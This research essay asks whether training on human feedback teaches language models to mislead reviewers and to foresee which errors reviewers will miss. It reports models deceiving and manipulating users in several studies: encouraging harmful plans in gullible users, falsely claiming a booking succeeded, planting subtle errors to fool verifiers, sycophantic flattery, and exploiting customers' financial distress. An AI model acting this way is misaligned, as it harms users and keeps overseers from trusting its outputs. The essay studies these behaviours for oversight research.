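The team also maintains that the misleading behaviour was unintended. It did not instruct the model to deceive anyone, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. It calls the study a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers build with a problem in order to study that problem, and says that intentionality is a spectrum. The team seems right about intent, but its position narrows the original claim. Wen and colleagues had presented their setup as standard practice and contrasted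 it with earlier work that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". A reward model that isn't given the text it is meant to check against is also quite brittle, whether or not anyone designed it to be hacked.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026), which Fluri co-supervised, that claims about what a model does and claims about why it does it need different kinds of evidence. They also criticise misalignment research for often reporting a single configuration. When they rescored the same model responses under different judging rules, the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The human study is good evidence that reviewers missed more of the errors made by the particular model tested. The claim that standard RLHF has this effect needed tests with other reasonable settings, and the corrected run suggests that the settings mattered a great deal.

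Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they object that the experiment reveals little about how strong the effect is when developers train on ratings from paid annotators, and they think the missing text inflated its results.

### Prediction without the story

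When a policy can't see the relevant part of the story, its confidence usually can't separate its wrong answers from its right ones. Suppose it correctly answers 12% of questions from the text it sees and guesses on the other 88%, with an even chance of being right. Out of 100 answers, 56 will be right (12 known and 44 guessed) and 44 will be wrong. Even if its confidence perfectly separates known answers from guesses, it will separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only (12 + 44 × 0.5) / 56, or about 0.61. Its confidence won't help rank the 44 wrong answers, because all of them were guesses with the same chance of being right.

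Models often answer even when they can tell that they are guessing. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), a paper on how models use the information in puzzles, notes that studies have consistently found models answering confidently without enough evidence. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of questions when it had no documents but only 18.6% once it had some, and that it often answered wrongly when the documents were insufficient. Yet when asked directly, the same model judged whether a text was sufficient with 93% accuracy. The QuALITY policy may have had similar information about when it was guessing, but its task required it to choose an answer and defend it.

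Training can still make such a policy more persuasive. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident arguments with many quotations, the policy can learn to write every argument that way. Reviewers will then accept more of its errors, even though it has no information about which errors they will miss.

One of the original results doesn't quite fit this account. If every argument had become more persuasive, reviewers should have accepted more right answers too, but nearly all of the additional answers they accepted were wrong. This could be because the reviewers had access to the story, which is a simpler explanation than the policy identifying which answers needed help. A right answer usually has support in the story even if its argument is poor, so a more persuasive argument should matter more for a wrong answer, which depends more on the evidence the argument supplies. Chance may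 also have contributed, since the samples were small.

The policy did have some information that might have helped it rank its errors. For instance, it could have identified which quotations it had copied from the visible part of the story and which it had invented. A reviewer who searches for an invented quotation won't find it, so this would help predict whether the reviewer catches the error. But the reward model couldn't check quotations, so training gave the policy no reason to use the distinction.

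The questions themselves also contain hints about which errors reviewers will miss. Pang, Parrish and colleagues asked people to answer each question after 40 seconds with the story, and labelled it hard if most of them got it wrong. The best model they tested without the story scored 38.2% on the hard questions, which implies about 48% on the others. The wrong options that a model picks without the story therefore seem to mislead hurried readers as well. A policy could use this to rank its errors slightly better than chance, but nobody has tested whether the ranking would match the verdicts of Wen's reviewers, who had more time and an argument to read.

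### Prediction in the programming task

The programming policy had more of the information it needed. It saw the full description of roughly 70% of the problems, and it wrote the code that each program's behaviour depends on. A capable enough model could find the bug, work out which inputs trigger it, and estimate whether a student writing a few small tests would try one of them. So the objection that the policy lacked the necessary information applies to only a minority of the problems.

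It is unclear whether this particular policy could do any of that. It was a small model that failed most of the problems, and its proxy reward did not depend on whether a program that passed the two simplest tests was correct. The policy could learn to avoid the bugs that small inputs expose without having any information about the bugs that remained.

For the other 30% of problems, the policy's input may have lacked a condition or an example from the end of the description. The policy could then have written a program that handled simple cases but broke a rule missing from its input. Much like the QuALITY policy, it would have lacked the information needed to detect the error.

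The existing verdicts could help show how much the missing text mattered. Of the 250 programming problems in the human study, about 175 should have descriptions that fit within the limit. If false acceptance rose as much on those as on the rest, missing text probably wouldn't explain the programming result. A similar check on QuALITY would be much less informative, because the policy would have seen enough of the story for only about 30 of the 250 questions.

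## Whether misleading reviewers requires a model of them

A rise in false acceptance like the one Wen and colleagues measured has two possible explanations. On the style account, training selects a way of writing that gets past reviewers more often, and the model has no information about the reviewers. On the reviewer-model account, the model has learned how reviewers judge and uses that knowledge case by case, for example by arguing differently for different readers. Only on the reviewer-model account would the model have the information it needs to predict which errors reviewers will miss.

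"Style" here means any fixed habit, including a habit of avoiding the bugs that small tests expose. The style account may therefore explain even the programs that passed the students' own tests.

### A toy example

Suppose a policy can write its wrong answers in style A or style B. Reviewers accept 40% of the wrong answers in style A and 65% of those in style B. If the policy uses style B with probability p, the false acceptance rate is:

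0.40(1 − p) + 0.65p = 0.40 + 0.25p

Raising p always raises the acceptance rate, so training that rewards acceptance pushes p towards 1. A policy that starts with style A ends up with style B, and misses rise by 25 points, about the size of the increases on QuALITY. This shift only requires that reviewers accept style B more often on average.

Training made the policy more misleading and removed the one feature it could have used to rank its wrong answers by how likely reviewers are to miss them. Halfway through training, when the policy used each style half the time, it could have forecast a 40% chance of a miss for style A and 65% for style B, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. After training, all its wrong answers are in style B, so the best it can do is forecast 65% for each one. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

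To see when knowledge of the reviewer would help, suppose that half of the reviewers are novices and half are specialists, who are more suspicious of style B:

| Reviewers | Accept wrong answers in style A | Accept wrong answers in style B |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20% | 80% |
| Specialists | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 40% | 65% |

The averages are the same as before, so a policy that can't tell the groups apart still settles on style B and gets 65% of its errors accepted. A policy that can tell them apart will use style B for novices and style A for specialists, and get 70% accepted. Information about the reviewer adds 5 percentage points, compared with 25 from the change of style. It would add nothing if style B worked better on both groups, or if the policy's input contained no clue about who would review the answer.

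Even the policy that adapts to its reviewers might not be able to predict their misses. It needs to learn which style works better on each group, but it doesn't need to learn that novices will miss 80% of its errors and specialists 60%.

### Tests that separate the accounts

| Test | Style account | Reviewer-model account |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reviewer described in the model's input | The outputs stay much the same | The outputs change to suit the new reviewer |
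| Show the outputs to reviewers who had no part in training | They miss more errors if they share the old reviewers' weaknesses | The same, but the model can also adapt to a description of someone with different weaknesses |
| Ask the model for detection forecasts, or probe for them | Errors in the same style get the same forecast | The forecasts rank errors by how likely reviewers are to miss them |

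If a language model can also mislead new reviewers, that is weak evidence by itself that it has a model of them. If most people are impressed by statistics, an argument full of statistics will fool people the language model has no information about. It would be much stronger evidence if the language model could adapt its arguments to a new reviewer from a description of that person.

A model might change its output in response to a reviewer's opinion because it treats the opinion as evidence about the question, so the change alone doesn't show that the model anticipates what the reviewer will notice.

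### Users who reward bad advice

The clearest example of a model treating people differently comes from training on simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it towards the highly rated ones and away from the poorly rated ones.

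One of their four settings resembled therapy, with users describing a harmful habit or plan. Williams and colleagues called users "gameable" if they gave better ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the habit or plan. The background text for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the text for the other users suggested that they were independent.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It made the same distinction between two users who differed only in their character traits. The result held when the background text did not state that the gameable users were gullible.

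A model can learn to target gameable users even when they are only 2% of all users. Suppose harmful encouragement earns 1 point from a gameable user and loses 1 point with anyone else, and good advice does the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.96 points, while giving harmful encouragement to gameable users and good advice to everyone else earns 1. The average gain is 0.04 points, but the difference in each conversation with a gameable user is 2 points. If the model can recognise those conversations, training can change its behaviour there without changing it elsewhere.

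This result passes the test of changing the reviewer, and the simplest version of the style account can't explain it. The model's outputs depended on information it had about how different users judge. But its model of the reviewer could be very simple. A rule with two branches, one for dependent users and one for everyone else, would produce the same behaviour but wouldn't help to rank errors shown to the same person.

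The gameable users gave high ratings because they liked the encouragement, not because they had mistaken a false statement for a true one. In another setting, which is closer to a missed error, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, got an error message, and learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. None of the users could see the error message, so the model had no need to distinguish between them. Neither setting shows a model choosing which false statements to make based on what a particular user would notice.

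When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from booking at all, which the filter caught less often. Selection during training with the filter in place could produce this change without the model anticipating anything, even though it looks like a strategic response to a better grader.

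Williams and colleagues also had a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before it replied. They gave it two versions of the same user, one with gameable traits and one without. The reasoning differed, and for the gameable version it sometimes described manipulating the user, usually for the user's own good. But the model had not reasoned in this way during training, and it found justifications for its harmful behaviour even when the researchers made this as difficult as possible. They concluded that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its decisions.

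All of the raters in these experiments were language models, but the researchers argue that a small minority of real users probably do reward bad advice, and that this would be enough. They add that paid annotators differ from users because a model normally has no information about which annotator will rate an output. It can therefore only learn tricks that work on annotators on average, like the policy in the toy example that couldn't tell novices from specialists, unless annotators chat with the model themselves and reveal something about who they are.

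RLHF with anonymous raters therefore does little to train a model to distinguish between reviewers. It could still train a model to distinguish between errors, and to write in one style when a flaw is easy to spot and another when it is not. The QuALITY policy had little chance to learn this because most of the story was missing from its input.

### Changing the person in the prompt

Newer models adapt their arguments to the person without special training on user feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They found out which of two options each model would recommend, then instructed it to promote the other. For example, a model that always recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher was told to promote the voucher. When the customer mentioned that money was extremely tight, the model cited this as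 a reason to take the voucher.

Each customer message had a matched version that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Jiang and colleagues measured how often the assistant used the customer's situation to promote its option, and how much more the instruction raised that rate for vulnerable customers than for matched ones. For nine open-source models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 points for distress. Twelve of the 15 models exploited one or both of these vulnerabilities. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the option it was told to promote.

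For customers who said they didn't understand the subject, the difference was −3.4 points. This fits poorly with the reviewer-model account, since these customers are presumably the least likely to notice bad advice. But the measure counts only replies that use the customer's situation as an argument, so it would not detect a model that exploited ignorance by leaving something out. The researchers also did not test whether any real customers were persuaded.

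In a cleaner experiment, reported in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The model earned 1 point for pointing out a wrong answer and s points for wrongly agreeing with it. They varied the grader by changing s between 0.5 and 1.5, to imitate evaluators who were more or less easily pleased by agreement.

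If the values of s are spread evenly, they average 1, so a model with no information about s gets as much reward on average by agreeing with wrong answers as by correcting them. A model that is given s can do better by correcting the user when s is below 1 and agreeing when it is above 1. Harris and colleagues described the evaluator's suggestibility in each prompt, then tested the model with a description of a completely unsuggestible evaluator, which had never appeared in training.

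Models trained with descriptions that matched the rewards had a false agreement rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions and 47.6% for models trained with descriptions that didn't match. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. Six produced models that responded strongly to the description, and the other three produced models that kept agreeing with wrong answers. The successful models changed their behaviour depending on the evaluator and adapted to a new one, so they pass two of the tests. But the evaluator was a formula and the prompt described its weakness, so the models did not have to work out what a person would overlook.

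Research on sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear, has produced more confusing results. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's stated opinion leads models to agree, regardless of the expertise the user claims. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the expertise claimed in that study was too vague, and that models do defer more to people with recognised authority in the right field, such as a board-certified physician on a medical question. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also shift towards answers attributed to sources other than the user, especially when the prompt describes the source as accurate.

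These results suggest that models treat opinions partly as evidence. They are weaker evidence about whether models can predict which errors reviewers will miss, because the experiments varied who had endorsed an answer but not who would check it. A physician who has endorsed a wrong answer will probably accept it from the model too, but a physician with no prior opinion is more likely than a layperson to catch the error. A better test would leave out all opinions and change only the description of the person checking the answer.

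### The GPT-4o update

About six months after Williams and colleagues published their warning about training on user ratings, OpenAI had a problem of this kind with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

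OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

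The episode shows that user ratings can reward the wrong behaviour outside a simulation, but it gives little evidence for choosing between the two accounts, because a generally more agreeable style would explain most of what OpenAI describes. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could have given the model the information it needed to treat users differently. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

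Some of OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the update's sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

### Solutions written for a small verifier

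In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied whether solutions that are easy for a small model to check are also easy for people to check. They trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge whether the solutions were correct. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

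The prover had two roles. The researchers rewarded the "helpful" role most for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and the "sneaky" role most for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so that it could learn from the earlier verifier's mistakes. They then retrained the prover from its original starting point.

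In the main human study, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made 15,983 judgements in total. Their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions improved over the rounds, and they became faster. Training against a small model therefore made the solutions easier for people to check.

People's accuracy fell when the researchers rewarded the prover only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer, began to solve each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. This is evidence for the style account, because training made the prover's work harder to review even though there was no reviewer for it to learn about.

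The evidence that sneaky solutions fooled people is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute for each solution, and their accuracy fell from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they may have become tired or careless. Practice would have raised their accuracy, so the true decline might have been larger. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

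In the same pilot, they tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. This reward is closer to ordinary RLHF than their others. They found no significant change in people's accuracy over three rounds, although a study with ten people could easily miss a moderate effect.

In the first round, a very small classifier could learn to distinguish the sneaky prover's wrong solutions from helpful ones almost perfectly, so the two roles had obviously different styles. By the last round, it could do little better than chance, so the sneaky prover was no longer getting wrong answers accepted by writing in a recognisable style of its own.

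One late solution was to a problem about two people sharing the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of wall. At 400 square feet per gallon, they need 2.875 gallons, so they have to buy three. The solution gave the quotient as 3.25, rounded it up to four gallons, and carried out every later step correctly. Another solution from the same round made a less subtle error, stating that November has 11 days.

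Training could produce errors like the one in the paint problem by selecting kinds of mistakes that the verifier tends to accept, so the prover would not need to estimate each mistake's chance of acceptance. The prover also had an advantage over a model making honest mistakes, because it was told to include a flaw.

The experiment addresses only one of the three tests, whether the effect carries over to new reviewers. It does for helpful solutions, and perhaps for sneaky ones, which suggests that small models and hurried people have some of the same difficulties. Kirchner and colleagues did not vary the reviewer described to the prover or ask the prover which errors the reviewer would miss.

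One result weakly supports the reviewer-model account. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the training rounds. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings. If they are right, a model might be better at predicting what another copy of itself will miss than what a person will miss.

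A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), trains a separate model to turn finished solutions into a form that is easier to check. It does not measure how well people can check the rewritten solutions, leaving that to future work.

### The human simulator

The strongest form of the reviewer-model account predates these experiments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of its actions, and carries out a sequence whose footage it expects people to judge favourably. The danger is that it finds a sequence in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake.

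To predict the footage correctly, the AI has to represent the theft somehow, so the developers want to train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But they can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator finds the AI's own information about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that. When a theft is invisible to people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

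Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong in a predictable way, a perfect direct translator matches 980 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

An AI with a human simulator would have nearly everything it needs to predict which errors reviewers will miss. If the AI has information that the diamond is gone, but the simulated person believes it is safe, a reviewer will probably miss the theft. This method goes far beyond the two-branch rule that could explain the results of Williams and colleagues, because it would work separately for every error.

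Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be human. They prove that every "robustly capable" agent will be an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that depends only on the agent's behaviour may still produce an evaluation simulator.

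Their example is an AI that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the AI could be learning to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

### Objections to the human simulator

One objection is that a human simulator has to model how people reason about everything relevant to the question, whereas a direct translator only needs to connect human concepts to information the AI already has. Training might therefore produce the direct translator first, especially if developers penalise complicated reporters.

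Christiano and colleagues considered this and were not reassured. The size of a human simulator depends on how complicated people's understanding is, which stays the same as AI systems improve. But the direct translator may become more complicated as the AI's way of representing the world diverges from ours. If the AI represents the world as individual atoms, for example, even finding the diamond could take a lot of translation.

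"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents penalising computation time as a more promising approach. A human simulator has to reason through the evidence as a person would, while a direct translator can reuse the reasoning the AI has already done. The penalty favours the direct translator only if the training questions are hard enough that simulating a person requires a lot of computation, and the report leaves open whether anyone could design such a set of questions.

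Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across similar cases. If two thefts are nearly identical but only one is visible on camera, a reporter that mentions only the visible one is suspect. But a more sophisticated bad reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent.

These replies show only that a human simulator is possible. Christiano and colleagues wanted methods that work in the worst case, so they rejected a method as soon as they could describe a plausible way for it to fail. They did not try to estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

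The first theorem of Friedl and colleagues also makes the very strong assumption that the agent is robustly capable, meaning that it chooses the highest-scoring behaviour under every possible change in its environment. If the evaluator rewards answers that match its own mistaken ones, such an agent will give them almost by definition. Real models fall well short of that standard.

Harris and colleagues discuss experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels but copied only some of its errors. They suggest that a strong model may ignore errors that are harder to learn than the truth, but pick up simple systematic ones, such as a preference for agreement.

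A model could fall between a fixed style and a full human simulator by learning rough rules about its reviewers, for example that they rarely check what a boat is made of or that they test programs on small inputs. It would then copy or exploit many of their mistakes without simulating anyone's reasoning. Such rules might help predict whether reviewers will miss familiar kinds of error but fail on unusual ones, so a test for a human simulator should include errors that the rules don't cover.

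Researchers can at least build a model that contains both the truth and someone's mistakes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob appears. The errors are meant to resemble mistakes a person might make. But these models were trained directly on Bob's answers, whereas a model trained on ratings would have to infer its reviewers' mistakes from the outputs they approved.

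## Whether models know of the flaws that reviewers overlook

Even if a model could simulate the reviewer perfectly, it could not predict that the reviewer would miss an error unless it also had information that its answer was wrong. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI measured how well models could recognise flaws in their own answers. Models have since become much better at finding errors, including many that people overlook.

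### Writing, recognising and explaining

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write critiques describing the flaws. Each model learned these tasks together, so any information it had about a mistake should have been available for each task.

To compare the abilities on one scale, they measured how good an answer each could produce or pick out:

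- For writing, they took the average quality of a single answer.
- For recognising flaws, the model wrote two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed.
- For critiquing, the model wrote two answers and a critique of each. People judged whether the critiques were valid and how severe the problems were, and the answer with the milder criticism won.

The gap between two abilities is the difference in quality between the answers they produce. Suppose we measure quality by how often the chosen answer beats one picked at random from the same pair, counting ties as half. Choosing at random then scores 50%, and choosing perfectly scores only 75%, because the random pick is the same as the chosen answer half the time.

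Recognising flaws worked better than plain writing on every task the models could do at all, so they had some information about which of their answers were poor. On summaries, recognising flaws also worked better than critiquing, by about the same amount at every model size. Saunders and colleagues suggest that even large models had relevant knowledge that they did not put into words. But critiquing worked better than recognising for addition and reading-comprehension questions. They also note that a model might rate a summary by its writing style without identifying any flaw. That kind of information would do little to help predict what a reviewer will notice.

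Reviewers who saw eight of the critiques found about 50% more flaws than reviewers working alone. On the model's own summaries, reviewers found something to criticise 54% of the time without critiques and 78% of the time with them.

Some of the extra criticisms could have been wrong, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and record what it was. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time without the model's help and 45% of the time with it. The summaries' writers considered about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases (73% without help and 71% with it). The model was therefore finding real flaws that reviewers would otherwise have missed, although people, rather than the model, had written them.

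### Bugs that paid reviewers missed

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors could run a critic model on the altered code, and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This skewed the collection towards bugs that are hard for models to find.

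Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' Python experience, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, and could run the program. Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, still each caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They think it would surely be possible to find people who could beat the models.

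The critics also flagged trivial issues and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. A longer list of reported problems is more likely to include the inserted bug, so part of the models' advantage came from reporting more. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the example with the critique, and 24% of the time found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and the critique may have swayed the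 person reviewing them. But many of the problems found this way were probably ones the first contractor had missed, and they occurred in ordinary work rather than in a test with planted bugs.

On hard competition problems, the critics did not significantly help contractors, who had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct. The critics could not spot the bugs either.

McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to classify code as tampered with or not. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. On the summaries, by contrast, recognising flaws had worked better than describing them. A model that fails to report an error in one format may still be able to find it in another, which complicates any claim about what it "knows".

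### Detection rates in 2025 and 2026

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful of the few recent studies that measure people and models on the same errors. It includes GPT-4's long answers to 222 medical exam questions, and 160 of those answers are flawed. A single clinician flagged 44% of the flawed answers and wrongly rejected 8% of the correct ones. OpenAI's o3-mini flagged 78% of the flawed answers and rejected none of the correct ones. The clinicians took their time, reporting a median of 29 minutes per question, and they could search the internet. However, most of them trained or worked in the UK, and the questions came from American exams.

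People did better on Lojban, a constructed language with a small community of speakers. An expert flagged 87% of the flawed sentences in a sample and wrongly rejected about 1% of the correct ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 92% on the larger set but rejected 30% of the correct sentences.

For harder material, researchers usually need experts just to establish what is correct. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 52 annotators check 1,860 steps in AI-written solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, averaging 90 minutes per solution before further review. GPT-5 flagged 79% of the wrong steps and accepted 94% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1, a weaker model, accepted nearly every step and flagged only 14% of the wrong ones. The study treated the annotators' verdicts as correct, so it has no separate figure for how many errors a mathematician would miss on a first reading.

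The same is true of most work on planted errors in scientific papers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 caught 71.6% of the planted errors when it worked through each paper passage by passage, and that six models together caught 83.3%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

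| Study | Errors | Caught by the best system | Caught by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | GPT-4's flawed medical answers | 78% | 44% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Bugs in short Python programs | 98% | 98% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Wrong steps in mathematical proofs | 79% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted errors in papers from eight subjects | 72% | Not measured |
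| Litvak | Planted errors in psychology papers | 71% | Not measured |

Other comparisons of AI systems give similar figures. The best systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) caught 70.6% of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81.1% in machine-learning papers. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the known issues in the 200 papers used by *K2-Horizon* (2026), but it found every known issue in only 92 of those papers.

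Models can sometimes find more errors than their scores suggest. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in conference submissions and tested two older open-weight models. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check each submission's claims. The study didn't test people on the same errors.

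Models also miss some errors that people notice. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions, whereas the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors. In *M-GATE* (2026), 29 of 53 models did no better than chance at detecting subtle grammatical errors that native speakers catch, though the researchers chose those items to be hard for models, which did much better on ordinary ones.

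### Errors in a model's own work

Most of these figures concern somebody else's mistakes. A model checking its own work may repeat the reasoning that led it astray.

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check one another's proofs and their own. Gemini caught a smaller share of errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot. Every model found Claude's errors easiest to spot. All three usually judged their own steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps, which suggests that they could recognise some of the errors they had made.

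The problem is clearer in *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), where models had to click on the right place in an image. When a model made an error, its second attempt repeated the error 64% to 83% of the time. Comparing GPT-6.1's answers with its own second attempts exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while comparing them with another model's answers exposed 14. The comparison with the other model also raised more alarms. With the number of alarms held equal, comparing GPT-6.1 with itself exposed 6 errors and comparing it with the other model exposed 9.

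A model might catch more of its errors if asked to look for flaws than if asked to repeat the task. Still, models are poor at predicting their own failures on exam questions, even though their internal activations carry information about whether they will succeed. The rates at which models detect other people's errors, or planted ones, probably overstate how many of their own errors they could make forecasts about.

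### From finding a flaw to foreseeing a miss

A model that finds a flaw a person has missed may still have no information about that person. CriticGPT, for example, reported problems in the "flawless" answers without estimating how likely a contractor was to overlook them.

For the 160 flawed medical answers, the percentages correspond to 125 flagged by o3-mini and 71 flagged by the clinician. The model therefore flagged at least 125 − 71 = 54 flawed answers that the clinician accepted. The number could be as high as 89, depending on how many flawed answers both flagged.

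Suppose o3-mini had forecast that the clinician would catch whatever it caught and miss whatever it missed. It would have been wrong about at least 54 of the 125 answers it flagged. It also couldn't have ranked those 125, because it would have made the same forecast for all of them.

Across all 160 answers, the value of this assumption depends on how much the answers flagged by the clinician overlap with those flagged by o3-mini. If the clinician flagged only answers that o3-mini also flagged, the forecasts would have an AUROC of about 0.70. If the two sets were unrelated, it would be 0.5, no better than guessing, and if they overlapped as little as the totals allow, it would be about 0.25. A high detection rate therefore doesn't show whether a model's own difficulty with an error predicts a person's.

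Flagging an answer is also easier than identifying what is wrong with it. o3-mini flagged 78% of the flawed medical answers and named the same error as the experts in 66%. GPT-5 marked at least one step as wrong in 94% of the flawed proofs, but when asked for the first wrong step, it was right in only 63%. A model that rejects an answer for the wrong reason has little basis for judging how easily reviewers would notice the real flaw.

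Records of which errors people caught and missed would still be very useful, because forecasts of detection have to be tested against such outcomes. For example, a researcher could score a model's forecasts for the flawed medical answers against the clinician's verdicts. Recchia and colleagues have published their data, so much of the expensive work is already done. But the errors are GPT-4's, so for any other model this would test only how well it predicts people's judgments of another model's mistakes.

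The records must include the errors that people caught as well as the ones they missed. A collection of the model's most impressive finds would contain only errors that people missed, so a forecaster could score perfectly by always predicting a miss.

Peer reviews are a more natural but messier source of records. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist praised GPT-5.2 for an important point about inconsistent definitions that no other reviewer had raised. Another noted that a point GPT-5.2 made about a different paper had been one of their own concerns. Reviewers seem to have missed the first flaw and caught the second, but a reviewer may notice a flaw and decide not to mention it.

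On 70 real machine-learning papers, Nguyen and colleagues found that AI systems commented on an average of 14.7 paragraphs per paper that the human reviewers did not, and the human reviewers commented on 9.0 that the AI systems did not. This disagreement also isn't enough to show that models know of flaws that reviewers overlook, because nobody established which of the comments were right. When the researchers released one of the systems to the public, users voted comments down most often for being false alarms.

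The record also has to include the reviewing conditions. For the last 170 of the 319 medical questions they originally collected, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, while the other clinicians' agreement barely changed. This one-sentence warning seems to have made only that clinician more sceptical, so a forecaster would need to know who had received the warning and how that person tends to respond.

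## Asking models to forecast what people find difficult

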